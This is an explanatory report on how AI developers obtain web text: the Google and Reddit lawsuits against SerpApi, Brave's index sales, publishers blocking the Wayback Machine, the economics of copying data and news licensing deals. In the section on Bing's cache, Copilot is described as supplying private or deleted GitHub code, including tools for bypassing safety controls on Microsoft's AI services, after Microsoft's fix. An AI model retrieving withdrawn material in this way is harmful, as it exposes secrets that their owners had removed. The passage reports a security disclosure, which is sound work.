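Google sued SerpApi under the same law in California on 19 December 2025. It estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* reports Google's claim that the volume had grown by as much as 25,000 per cent in two years. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google said that it honours websites' instructions about crawling, while scrapers like SerpApi "give sites no choice at all". SerpApi answered that it supplies only what anyone can see in a browser, and that Google wants to limit competition.

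Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Reddit ruling. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she permanently dismissed the claims over results pages that contain only uncopyrighted material, such as links and facts, because the DMCA protects only copyrighted works. She let Google try again with the claims over pages that contain licensed material, such as a photograph in a Knowledge Panel, the box of information that Google shows beside some results.

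According to Search Engine Journal, the judge couldn't tell whether the copyright owners had authorised Google to use SearchGuard for the licensed material, because Google said it had licences but didn't give their terms.

Google filed a new complaint on 10 August, this time saying that its permission came from its contract with Reddit, from two other content suppliers that it didn't name, and from its own privacy policy. On 9 November the judge found all four sources inadequate. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to file a third version and said the case would otherwise end for good.

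Google also won several points that could help other companies. Novaknown reports that the judge accepted that disguising browsers and changing addresses are forms of circumvention. She also held that a company can break the law by offering such a service even if it makes no sale.

### Why the two cases came out differently

| | Reddit's case (New York) | Google's case (California) |
|---|---|---|
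| Material at issue | Users' posts, and some of Reddit's own | Search results, later only licensed content in them |
| Could it be under copyright? | Plausibly, even as snippets | Not the links and facts |
| Did the copyright owners authorise SearchGuard? | Plausibly | Google didn't show it |
| Did SerpApi get round SearchGuard? | Plausibly | Adequately alleged |
| Outcome | Most DMCA claims continue | Dismissed twice |

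In July the difference was mostly in how much detail each company gave. Engelmayer pointed out that Reddit had described specific restrictions in its contracts, while Google had said only that it "ha[d] licenses". But by November Google was relying on its contract with Reddit too, and it still lost. The part of the contract that Novaknown quotes bars Google from letting others extract and sell the content, but includes nothing about a technical barrier. Reddit could also show how permission had passed from its users to Reddit and then to Google. That may explain the different results, or the two judges may disagree about how much the owners must have agreed to. Neither judge has to follow the other, and an appeals court may have to settle the question.

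Google is also in an awkward position because, to win, it has to argue that its search results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which it copied from their websites. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a non-profit, told Ars Technica that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner".

Even a complete victory for Reddit might not help smaller sites much. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that businesses are in a stronger position if they document who may use their data and who must protect it. Most bloggers and local newspapers have no such contract with Google. They can add a `nosnippet` tag to keep Google from showing any of the page's text in its results. That leaves scrapers with little more than a title and a link, but it gives human searchers less reason to click.

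### Brave and the licensing of search indexes

A developer doesn't need to scrape Google if another search engine, such as Brave, will sell its results. Brave built its index on technology it bought in 2021 from Cliqz, a German search company. Brave browser users can agree to send anonymous data about their searches and the pages they visit, which helps Brave decide what to index. Its crawler then fetches the pages.

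Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself by name. Brave says this is because many sites admit only Google and would block a smaller search engine if they could recognise it. Instead, it promises not to crawl any page that is closed to Google's crawler. A publisher therefore can't use robots.txt to block Brave without also blocking Google, and few publishers can do without appearing in Google's search results.

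Brave began selling access to its search index in 2023. Customers send a query and get back links with extracts from the pages, which they can give to a language model. Brave has also offered plans that let customers store the results and use them to train models, although they still receive only extracts and not a copy of the whole index.

In February 2025 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, demanded that Brave stop copying its articles. In March Brave asked a federal court in California to declare that indexing News Corp's sites is lawful. News Corp countersued in July 2026, and in November the New York Times and the Daily News filed their own suits. The publishers' claims remain allegations. The AI companies that buy Brave's results are not defendants.

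Brave's main defence is fair use. It argues that a search engine has to copy pages to index them, and that the copies serve a new purpose, helping people find the originals. No search engine could operate if it had to negotiate with every website first. Brave also presents itself as a small rival to Google, and a rule requiring licences would probably favour the company that can best afford them.

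This argument is fairly strong for Brave's own search page, where a reader sees a short extract and can click through to the article. It is weaker for the results Brave sells to AI companies. If a chatbot uses several extracts to answer a question in full, the reader may have no reason to visit the newspaper, and the extracts have helped to replace the article. Brave can reply that it supplies the same extracts in both cases and doesn't control what its customers do with them. But it charges for AI use specifically, so it can hardly say it didn't expect that use. A court could accept the copying Brave needs for its search engine and still object to these sales.

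## Web archives and caches as a source of withdrawn pages

A search engine like Brave mostly needs the current version of a page. Web archives keep old versions on purpose, so a page can stay readable there after its owner has deleted it, rewritten it or put it behind a paywall. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which has saved pages since 1996. Reddit and hundreds of news sites now block its crawlers because they fear AI companies will take their text from it. There is little public evidence that AI companies do this on a large scale, and most of the blocks affect only pages the Archive hasn't saved yet.

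### How the Wayback Machine saves and shows pages

The Internet Archive runs several crawls at once, some lasting months. One started from 256,796,456 addresses and followed links up to three steps from each. Anyone can also save a single page with Save Page Now. Internet Archive's *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine* lists other ways to add pages. Subscribers to Archive-It, a paid service, choose which sites the Archive crawls for them and how often. Archive Team, a volunteer group, also saves sites, and many of its pages end up in the Wayback Machine. A robots.txt line that names one of the Archive's crawlers doesn't apply to the volunteers' software.

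The address of each saved copy, or capture, includes the date and time it was saved, so 20180828184608 means 18:46:08 on 28 August 2018. A reader can enter a page's original address, pick a date and see the page roughly as it was then. If a newspaper publishes an article for free on Monday and moves it behind a paywall on Friday, a capture from Tuesday still has the full text.

Web archives keep successive versions of edited pages. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* has a timeline showing 879 captures and four distinct versions of one vaccine-safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

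The Wayback Machine misses a lot, however. The Boston College Law Library warns its students that the crawlers can overlook a page that nothing links to. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. According to the Internet Archive, its data scientist Sawood Alam found about 15 per cent of the vanished pages in the Wayback Machine. Most withdrawn pages are therefore missing from it, though it probably covers major newspapers much better than the average site. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, so another archive had copies even of the pages that the Wayback Machine lacked.

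### Reading one page and downloading millions

Common Crawl offers its files for bulk download, whereas the Wayback Machine is meant for reading particular pages. According to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, the Archive won't package a whole site even for an owner who has lost it. A developer who wants a newspaper's old articles from the Wayback Machine has to request them one by one.

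At one request per second, copying a million articles from the Wayback Machine would take about 12 days, and copying a trillion pages would take almost 32,000 years. A scraper could therefore copy a newspaper but not the whole Wayback Machine. If the Archive didn't notice, the scraper could go faster by spreading its requests over many computers.

Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says the Archive limits how fast visitors can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the Archive also prevents bulk downloads of some sites' material and works with Cloudflare to monitor bots. Tighter limits can hinder ordinary readers. In early 2026, an anonymous commenter on a Techdirt article complained that the Archive had blocked them for 15 minutes after two pages.

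These limits protect against bulk collection for training much better than they protect against retrieval. An AI assistant that opens one archived article to answer a question looks much like a human reader, and no reasonable limit would stop it.

A publisher's pages can still be scraped from an archive even if its own site refuses AI crawlers. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, points out in a comment quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) that neither AI scrapers nor the Archive apply the original site's robots.txt rules to archived copies. The Archive could apply them to crawlers that identify themselves, since it knows each capture's original address, but not to scrapers that imitate human visitors.

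### Who blocks the Archive, and how

Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would block the Wayback Machine. The Verge reports that the archive is now allowed to save only Reddit's home page, not posts, comments or profiles. Free archived copies undercut the licences that Reddit sells to AI companies.

The New York Times followed late in 2025 with what it calls a "hard block", which uses technical measures as well as a robots.txt rule to keep the Archive's crawlers out. The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to scrape its paywalled articles, including OpenAI's and the Archive's.

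The Guardian chose a narrower restriction. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), the newspaper removed itself from the Archive's APIs, the interfaces that let other programs request data, and had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's URL search, but it doesn't block the crawler. Its home pages and topic pages are still available. Pixel Envy notes that the Guardian's Robert Hahn was mainly worried about the APIs and considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well structured.

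In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of four Archive crawlers. Techdirt reports that 87 per cent of them belonged to one American company, USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, which leaves about 31 sites with other owners. The count therefore reflects one company's policy more than the news industry's, although the remaining sites include some of the world's best-known newspapers.

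By May, Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local outlets that limited the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). That count covers only local outlets, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how fast the blocks spread.

Publishers have different worries. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said that archived articles would go to the big AI companies and to everyone building a smaller AI product. The Baltimore Banner says it blocks the Archive only because chatbots might cite its stories improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). A chatbot that cites a story has usually retrieved it, so limits on bulk downloads would do little to address the Banner's concern.

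### Do AI companies take text from the Archive?

The Times and Reddit both say that AI companies take their content from the Internet Archive. Graham James, a Times spokesperson, told reporters that the companies use it "in violation of copyright law to directly compete with us". Tim Rathschmidt, Reddit's spokesperson, said Reddit had learned of "instances where AI companies violate platform policies" and scrape the Wayback Machine. Ars Technica's *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping* reports that Reddit wouldn't confirm which companies, and James didn't name any in his statement.

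Both companies have something to gain from the accusation, since Reddit sells licences and the Times is suing OpenAI. They may also be saving evidence for court. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the companies mean a few scraped pages or millions.

Other publishers have less evidence. Andrew Deck, who reported the story for Nieman Lab with Hanaa' Tameez, said that many publishers acted out of fear and that none could point to a particular AI company or other direct evidence. The Guardian said it had not documented any cases and was acting as a precaution.

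A 2023 Washington Post analysis found Internet Archive data in C4, a dataset the Post describes as a snapshot of 15 million websites. The Next Web cites the analysis as showing that this data had appeared in "major AI training datasets", but C4 was the only dataset the Post studied. C4 comes from Common Crawl, so the Archive's pages must have reached it because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visited the Archive's website, not because Google scraped the Wayback Machine.

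The Post's finding is weak evidence for the publishers' claim, but it reveals a different problem. Even if a newspaper refuses CCBot, Common Crawl could still contain the Archive's copy of an article under the Archive's address, as with any repost.

In May 2023, someone tried to extract text from the Archive in bulk. The Desk (2023) reports that 64 machines rented from Amazon sent tens of thousands of requests per second, which took the Archive offline for about an hour. The machines requested text files made from scanned books and documents, not captured web pages. The Archive could hardly have missed so many requests, but it might not notice a slower scraper.

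The Archive quotes Deck to support its view that publishers' concerns are "unfounded", but Deck did not go that far. Publishers' lack of evidence isn't surprising, because requests for their pages on the Wayback Machine go to the Archive's servers, where publishers can't see them. The Archive is in a much better position to know whether scraping occurs, and Graham's assurance that it responds to new scraping patterns "as they emerge" suggests it sees some. It could help settle the question by publishing figures on how much scraping it detects and how much of that gets through.

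Some AI companies have probably taken pages this way, but no public evidence so far shows that any major model depends on them. A developer would find Common Crawl easier to use for most old articles. The Wayback Machine would be more useful for pages that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never saved, or for sites that blocked it early.

### What happens to the old captures

When a publisher blocks the Archive's crawlers, they can no longer save its new articles, but an article they saved in 2021 stays readable unless the publisher also gets the Archive to exclude it.

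The Internet Archive used to remove pages automatically when site owners opted out. In 2013, it told them that a robots.txt rule blocking its crawler would stop future visits and also remove existing pages from the Wayback Machine. A new rule therefore also applied to copies made years earlier, much as Nottingham later proposed for AI training.

The policy had a serious flaw. When a business closed and another company bought its web address, the new owner's robots.txt could hide everything the old business had published. In a 2017 blog post, the Internet Archive said that it received complaints about such disappearances almost daily. It had already stopped consulting robots.txt for US government and military sites, and it planned to do the same more widely. The change was gradual. In *robots.txt now deletes archive.org wayback machine*, forum user tangor (2018) quotes an Archive statement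 from April 2018 about a blog whose old captures had vanished automatically after someone added a rule aimed at the Wayback Machine.

A developer who applied current robots.txt files to old training data would have the same problem, because a company that bought an abandoned domain could opt out a dead blogger's posts, or make them available again by removing the blogger's own opt-out.

Site owners now have to ask the Internet Archive to exclude old captures. Its help page *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* tells them to email the URLs, the period to exclude and the dates when they controlled the site. Staff review the request, but exclusion is not guaranteed. Under the Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, each request can cover only one domain or user account. People can ask for their own social network posts to be excluded, but being mentioned on a page is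 usually not enough.

| Measure | Example | New captures | Captures already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in robots.txt | Most USA Today Co. sites | Should stop, if the crawler obeys | Stay, unless the owner also asks for exclusion |
| Hard block | New York Times | Stop, if the block works | Stay, unless the owner also asks for exclusion |
| Removal from APIs and search by address | Guardian | Can continue | Articles become harder to reach |
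| Exclusion | Des Moines Register | Not available to readers | Hidden |

Publishers can also close off their old pages. For example, anyone who looks up the address of the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. newspaper, in the Wayback Machine gets a message saying that the Archive has excluded it.

Exclusion from the Wayback Machine appears to hide captures without erasing them. Archive Team's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions* includes xenu.net, the earliest known exclusion, which had become available again by February 2024. Hiding a page works better here than at Common Crawl, where anyone can still download the underlying files. Outsiders generally need the Archive's website or APIs to reach a capture, so they have no easy way to get one that is hidden there. But exclusion doesn't remove copies that people made while the page was available.

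### What the blocks cost

EFF's *Blocking the Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares publishers' blocking of the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. Publishers edit and remove stories, sometimes without saying so, and the Archive is often the only place to check the original text. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles. If a newspaper blocks the Archive and later closes, its website may disappear with no public copy.

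Publishers also lose a useful source when they block the Wayback Machine. Graham recalls that a senior researcher at the New York Times told him the paper had found material there that was missing from its own archives. DW reports that in 2026 USA Today used the Wayback Machine to investigate how the US immigration authority held back information about detention, while the newspaper's parent company was blocking the Archive's crawlers.

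EFF makes a good case that the blocks damage the historical record, but it offers little support for the other claim in its article's title, that the blocks won't stop AI. Developers can get news articles from Common Crawl, scrapers and reposts, but a publisher might still reasonably close one route while working on the others, particularly if it thinks the Archive has copies that developers can't easily find elsewhere. But the publisher gets whatever protection the block provides, while most of the harm falls on future readers and historians.

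The Guardian's approach reduces that harm. If the Archive keeps saving articles but doesn't let programs fetch them, historians may be able to read them later. One Techdirt reader went further and suggested that publishers send the Archive a private feed, which it would store now and open to researchers later. Both arrangements depend on the Archive keeping its promises. Publishers seem to expect that it will, since Hahn calls it a good citizen of the web.

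Some archives are less cooperative. Another Techdirt reader says that archive.today, whose operator is anonymous, ignores exclusion requests and bypasses paywalls. Blocking the Wayback Machine may send more readers to it.

### Private code in Bing's cache

Search engines also keep copies, called caches, of the pages they index. They usually replace or delete these copies after visiting the page again. In 2024 the Israeli security company Lasso found that a cached copy could remain after the owner made the page private.

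Lasso accidentally made one of its code repositories public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It soon made the repository private again, and the repository's address then returned an error. ChatGPT could sometimes confirm that the repository existed but couldn't supply its contents. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, gave Lasso data from it. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored the pages while they were public, and that Copilot seemed to be reading the stored copies.

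To find out how common this was, Lasso used a public log of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some time in 2024. It requested each one from GitHub to see which were now private or deleted, searched Bing for cached pages from those, and scanned the pages for passwords and other secrets. It recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The material contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

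Lasso extracted this material from Bing's cache, so the figures don't show that it got 20,580 repositories out of Copilot. Its report doesn't give the number of missing repositories it searched for, so the share that survived in the cache is unknown. Lasso, which sells AI security products, advises companies to assume that anything public even for a moment has been compromised. This is sensible advice about passwords, but Bing's cache would not contain a page that Bing never visited while the page was public.

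Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity and called the caching acceptable, but removed links to cached pages from Bing's results and closed the site that served them. According to Lasso's report, this took two weeks, while the company's press release, Lasso (2025), dates the change to January 2025.

Copilot could still access cached pages that people could no longer open. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso read that Microsoft was taking legal action against a group accused of making tools to bypass the safety controls on Microsoft's AI services. The code was no longer visible on GitHub, but Copilot supplied it when Lasso asked.

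In this case, the owners had gone beyond stating a preference by deleting the pages or putting them behind a login, yet an AI system could still retrieve the text. Microsoft had the central control that Hazaël-Massieux saw as an advantage of search engines over open crawl archives, but its first fix blocked human readers and not its own AI assistant.

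## Why copies leak and what they are worth

When Bing stored pages of Lasso's code, Lasso still had all its code. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which nobody else can have once someone has used it. Any number of companies can train models on the same million labelled images at once.

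A good is excludable if its owner can stop people from using it without paying or asking. Jones and Tonetti think companies can make data "highly excludable" by encrypting it and monitoring its use. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, keep their driving data private. But those companies don't have to show anyone their data, whereas a newspaper publishes articles for strangers to read, and every reader gets a copy. The newspaper can turn away crawlers it recognises, but it has little control over what other visitors do with their copies. So a public page, besides being non-rival, is only weakly excludable.

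Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data "only partially excludable" because it is easy to copy. They also say data has become "effectively excludable" now that many sites restrict crawling and AI use. The second claim seems too strong for public pages, since the new restrictions don't affect the copies in old crawls.

The argument about withholding assumes that some intermediary has a reason to supply copies and some developer has a reason to take them. Because data is non-rival, an intermediary gives up little by supplying a copy, but it still needs a motive.

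### The chance of closing every route

Suppose an article can reach AI developers by k routes, such as Common Crawl, a scraping service or a repost, and the publisher has a 0.9 chance of closing each one. If the routes are independent, the chance of closing them all is 0.9^k, which is 0.59 for 5 routes, 0.35 for 10 and 0.12 for 20. To have a 0.9 chance of closing all 20, the publisher would need about a 0.995 chance of closing each one.

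The 0.9 is only an illustration, and real routes differ. The chance of closing them all can't be higher than the chance of closing the hardest one. For a 2021 article that people have already downloaded from Common Crawl, that chance is practically zero, however many other routes there are. The calculation is more useful for an article that comes out tomorrow.

Real routes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a common rule, such as a law that every supplier obeys, has a 0.5 chance of working and closes every route if it does. If it fails, the publisher has a 0.8 chance of closing each route separately. The chance of closing any single route is still 0.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), but the chance of closing them all is much higher than if the routes were independent.

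| Routes | Independent | Common rule works half the time | All routes open or close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

A dominant network provider, such as Cloudflare, can have a similar effect on some of the routes. Suppose that six of ten routes start with a visit to the publisher's own server, and that the provider has a 0.9 chance of blocking all six at once. Those six then count as one route. The other four use copies stored elsewhere, so the publisher's overall chance of blocking all ten is 0.9 × 0.9^4, or 0.59 instead of 0.35. The provider could raise this to 0.66 at most by improving its blocking, because it has no control over the stored copies.

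Publishers could instead rely on developers to check everything they receive against refusals, however it reached them. If 20 developers each independently have a 0.9 chance of doing this, the chance that all of them do is again 0.12.

Closing one route can send people to another, as when a reader who can't find an article in the Wayback Machine tries archive.today. This can make the publisher's chances worse than if the routes were independent. If exactly one route stayed open whenever the publisher failed, the routes' chances of staying open would add up. The publisher would then have a 0.5 chance of closing all of five routes, and no chance of closing all of ten.

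### When buyers can resell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that information is hard to sell without legal protection because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so "destroy the monopoly". Arrow thought that property rights could be only a partial barrier, because it is difficult to define one item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. He also saw an advantage in incomplete protection, since society gets the most from existing information by distributing it freely, although free distribution gives nobody a reason to produce more.

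*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) analyzes how resale affects the price of information. In its simplest example, a seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. The three meet in random pairs, and a pair that trades splits the gain equally. If buyers can't resell, each pays ½ and the seller earns 1 in total.

Now suppose that buyers can resell. Once the first buyer has the information, the second can get it from either of two people. Each of them risks losing the sale to the other, while the buyer risks only a short delay. The price the second buyer pays simplifies to

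p = 1/(2 + m)

where m is the rate at which any given pair meets, divided by the rate at which people discount the future. If a pair meets once a month on average and people discount by 10 per cent a year, m is 12/0.1 = 120, and the price is less than 1 per cent of what the information is worth. It approaches zero as meetings become more frequent. Copying is free in this model. If it cost something, competition would presumably push the price towards that cost.

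Buyers who expect the information to become almost free will wait rather than pay to be first, so the first price also approaches zero.

The original seller can still earn something by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to anyone else until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer gains nothing by waiting for a cheaper copy, because nobody else will have one to sell. That buyer pays ½, and later buyers pay almost nothing. With ten buyers, the seller earns about ½ instead of the 5 she would get if resale were impossible.

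The seller can recover nearly all of the 5 if she collects the money before releasing any information. She first sells nine tokens that have no use in themselves. The buyer left without a token must buy the information first, at ½, and the nine token holders then get it for almost nothing. Each buyer will therefore pay close to ½ for a token. Ali and colleagues point out that this works only if the seller can collect from everyone in advance, and that she may earn nothing from buyers who arrive later.

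The model assumes that the seller has no copyright and that buyers can get the information only from someone who has it. A publisher does have copyright, but putting an article on the open web gives copies to many people before any developer has paid. In the model, the seller can charge a substantial price only before that happens. Free collections such as Common Crawl, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say provide a "competitive floor" for data markets, act more like a ceiling on what a publisher can charge for old articles they already contain.

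However, the resellers earn almost nothing either. Ali and colleagues note that nobody in their model buys information to resell it, which weakens one obvious reason for intermediaries to supply copies. Jones and Tonetti add that companies may hoard data for fear of helping competitors. An AI developer with a good private crawl likewise has little reason to share it.

In practice, the suppliers have other motives. Common Crawl gives its archive away for research, and scraping services charge for collecting pages and getting past barriers. Neither competes with the developers who use its copies. This supports the assumption about supply, which holds mainly because copying is so cheap that even a weak motive is enough for someone to provide copies.

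### When a rival has the same facts

A developer may not need a copy of an article if another newspaper has reported the same facts. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar problem with personal data, where one person's disclosure reveals something about others.

In their example, an online platform wants to predict the characteristics of two users and values full information about either one at 1. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. The second values hers at v, which may be much higher. But if the correlation ρ between their characteristics is close to 1, the platform can learn nearly everything about the second user from the first user's data. The second user then has little privacy left to protect, so she will accept almost any price. Her sale also reveals the first user's information, so the first user's price collapses as well.

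If each user's data describes her exactly, the first user's data removes a share ρ² of the platform's uncertainty about the second. The second user's own data can reveal only the remaining 1 − ρ², so the lowest price she would accept falls from v to v(1 − ρ²). That is 19 per cent of her original price when the correlation is 0.9, and about 2 per cent when it is 0.99. She may still care a great deal about privacy despite accepting a low price, and when v is high the sale can do far more harm than good.

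In the fuller model, each user's data is a noisy measurement, so a second user's data is useful even if the two users are identical. If the noise is as large as the variation between users, the second user's data adds a third as much information as it would on its own.

The reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues applies fairly well to news, though they don't discuss publishers. If five newspapers report a company's quarterly profit, a developer needs only one of them to learn the figure. About half of the publishers in IPTC's survey block no AI crawler. If each of the five newspapers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing access, the chance of all five refusing would be about 3 per cent. A fifth report may still help to confirm the other four, but its publisher can't charge much for the facts in it.

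Refusing protects the newspaper more if it has something its rivals lack, such as an exclusive investigation, a columnist or tested recipes. Even then, other outlets may summarise an important investigation within hours. A novelist or photographer is in a better position, because someone who wants a particular photograph of a bridge won't be satisfied with another person's photograph of it. But a developer that wants a model to recognise bridges can use almost any picture of one.

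Publishers have responded by trying to act together. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that in October 2026 the New York Times joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing. Another group, the Internet Licensing Collective, signed its first customer, Yahoo, in November. Yahoo will pay a single fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout, and publishers will get a share that depends on how Yahoo uses their work.

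In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) reports that the fee rises with revenue, but the collective wouldn't disclose the amount. She also cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. That figure comes from an economic model and doesn't show what any company has agreed to pay.

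Publishers in a collective decide less independently, so the collective can set a common rule for them. But it has no control over publishers who don't join, and if enough of those publishers cover the same news, a developer can do without the members' version of the facts.

### Why developers pay anyway

Developers still pay for licences, which is surprising if copies are nearly free. Amazon signed a deal in 2025 to train AI on the New York Times, according to Digiday, although anyone can download millions of the newspaper's pages from Common Crawl. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the deal lasts at least three years.

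Few companies disclose their prices. The table lists seven deals from 2025 and 2026.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Payment | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and OpenAI | January 2025 | Includes funding for four local newsrooms | Articles for ChatGPT's answers, for three years |
| Associated Press and Google | January 2025 | Undisclosed | Real-time news for Gemini |
| People Inc. and Meta | December 2025 | Undisclosed | Flat access for several years |
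| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | New articles for retrieval, and archives for training |
| Associated Press and Anthropic | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Election-night polling data |
| Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo | November 2026 | Undisclosed, linked to revenue | Members' content for AI search |
| Condé Nast and Meta | Reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | A licence for several years |

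News Corp also signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024, which TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* puts at more than $250 million. At full value, the two deals would bring in about $25 million a quarter, or about 1 per cent of the $2.28 billion in revenue that News Corp reported for its latest quarter. Licensing existing articles costs very little, so most of the money is profit, and the deals matter more to News Corp's net income, which was $215 million for the quarter. Part of OpenAI's payment is in credits for its own services, which may be worth less to News Corp than cash.

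Most publishers can't expect anything like this. OpenAI was reportedly offering some of them $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, told AdNews that the big deals are outliers and that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

The deals usually include several things that a free copy lacks, and freshness is the easiest to isolate. On 3 November 2026, the night of the US midterm elections, Anthropic's assistant Claude answered questions with up-to-the-minute polling data from the Associated Press (AP). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites an Adweek report that Anthropic had bought a licence just before the vote. In August, media executives had said that the company considered its use of publishers'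 content fair use and had no plans for licensing deals.

Anthropic could hardly have got this data from an archive, since Common Crawl's November crawl didn't begin until three days after the election. A scraper can work much faster, as Reddit's test post showed, but its copy of a count that changes every few minutes is soon out of date. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Adweek report, adds that Claude had struggled with questions about current events because it lacked publishers' latest articles. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to make the company negotiate. If the summary is right, blocking gave them some bargaining power over new material, though it didn't affect old copies.

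The Associated Press (AP) has sold material to at least five AI companies. It licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and later agreed to provide its vote counts through the 2028 elections, MediaPost reports. Google and Anthropic followed. AP also joined Microsoft's marketplace, where AI companies pay according to use, Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports. Apple is the latest buyer, according to AP's *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026).

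In the resale model, AP should have earned very little after its first sale. But OpenAI is unlikely to resell the feed to its competitor Google, and AP's contracts presumably forbid it. AP also has new information to sell every minute, which nobody else has yet. A multiyear deal also resembles payment in advance, since the developer commits to paying for articles that haven't been written.

Money seems to be moving towards fresh material. Rob Kelly, who tracks 99 licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 per cent. But a deal can include training without emphasising it, so the decline in training deals may be smaller than it looks. News Corp's agreement with Meta, for example, covers both uses.

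Developers also pay for completeness. Common Crawl's copy of a newspaper has gaps, while the publisher can provide the whole archive in a clean format. Some material was never on the open web. HarperCollins, for example, licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say the publisher splits equally with the author. Developers have paid $1 to $4 a minute for video. These are prices for text and video whose owners can still exclude people, so they are a poor guide to the value of an article that anyone can read.

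Steady access matters to a company building a product, and a supply of scraped search results may stop if Google improves its defences or a court rules against the scraper. People Inc. describes its agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", so Meta can use as many articles as it likes without paying more for each one. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, links Meta's deals to the spread of its assistant, Muse, which needs local news and sport in every country it enters. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but that includes Apple News and other sources, so Meta's share is unknown.

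A licence also reduces legal risk. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, and Kelly expects the New York Times to do the same. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that a buyer can't tell from a dataset whether the seller had the right to sell it. That risk is much lower when a developer buys articles from the publisher that owns them, though the developer may still need permission for a freelance photograph on the same page.

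Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain every deal. No news publisher had sued Anthropic when it bought AP's data, though the company was preparing to go public and may have wanted to avoid a dispute. Legal safety probably explains more of Amazon's deal with the Times, because so much of the newspaper's text was already available.

### What a licence sells

A publisher that licenses an old public article is mainly selling permission to use it. If the licence also covers future articles, the publisher is selling early and dependable delivery too, which it can withhold even when it can't control copies of what it has already published. A high price for a licence covering both therefore doesn't show that the old text is scarce.

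The money from data deals goes to whoever controls access to the text or can grant permission to use it, who often isn't the person who wrote it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators. Google pays Reddit for posts that Reddit's users wrote, because Reddit runs the servers. Le Monde is an exception, because its journalists get 25 per cent of the revenue, a share they won through their union.

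Licensing also does little to keep text away from developers who haven't paid. News Corp can license its articles to OpenAI and Meta while a smaller company trains on old News Corp articles from FineWeb. A local newspaper has little to offer that a developer can't already get for free if its archive has been on the open web for years, it has no live data, and it can't afford to sue.

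## Whether the law reaches copies held by others

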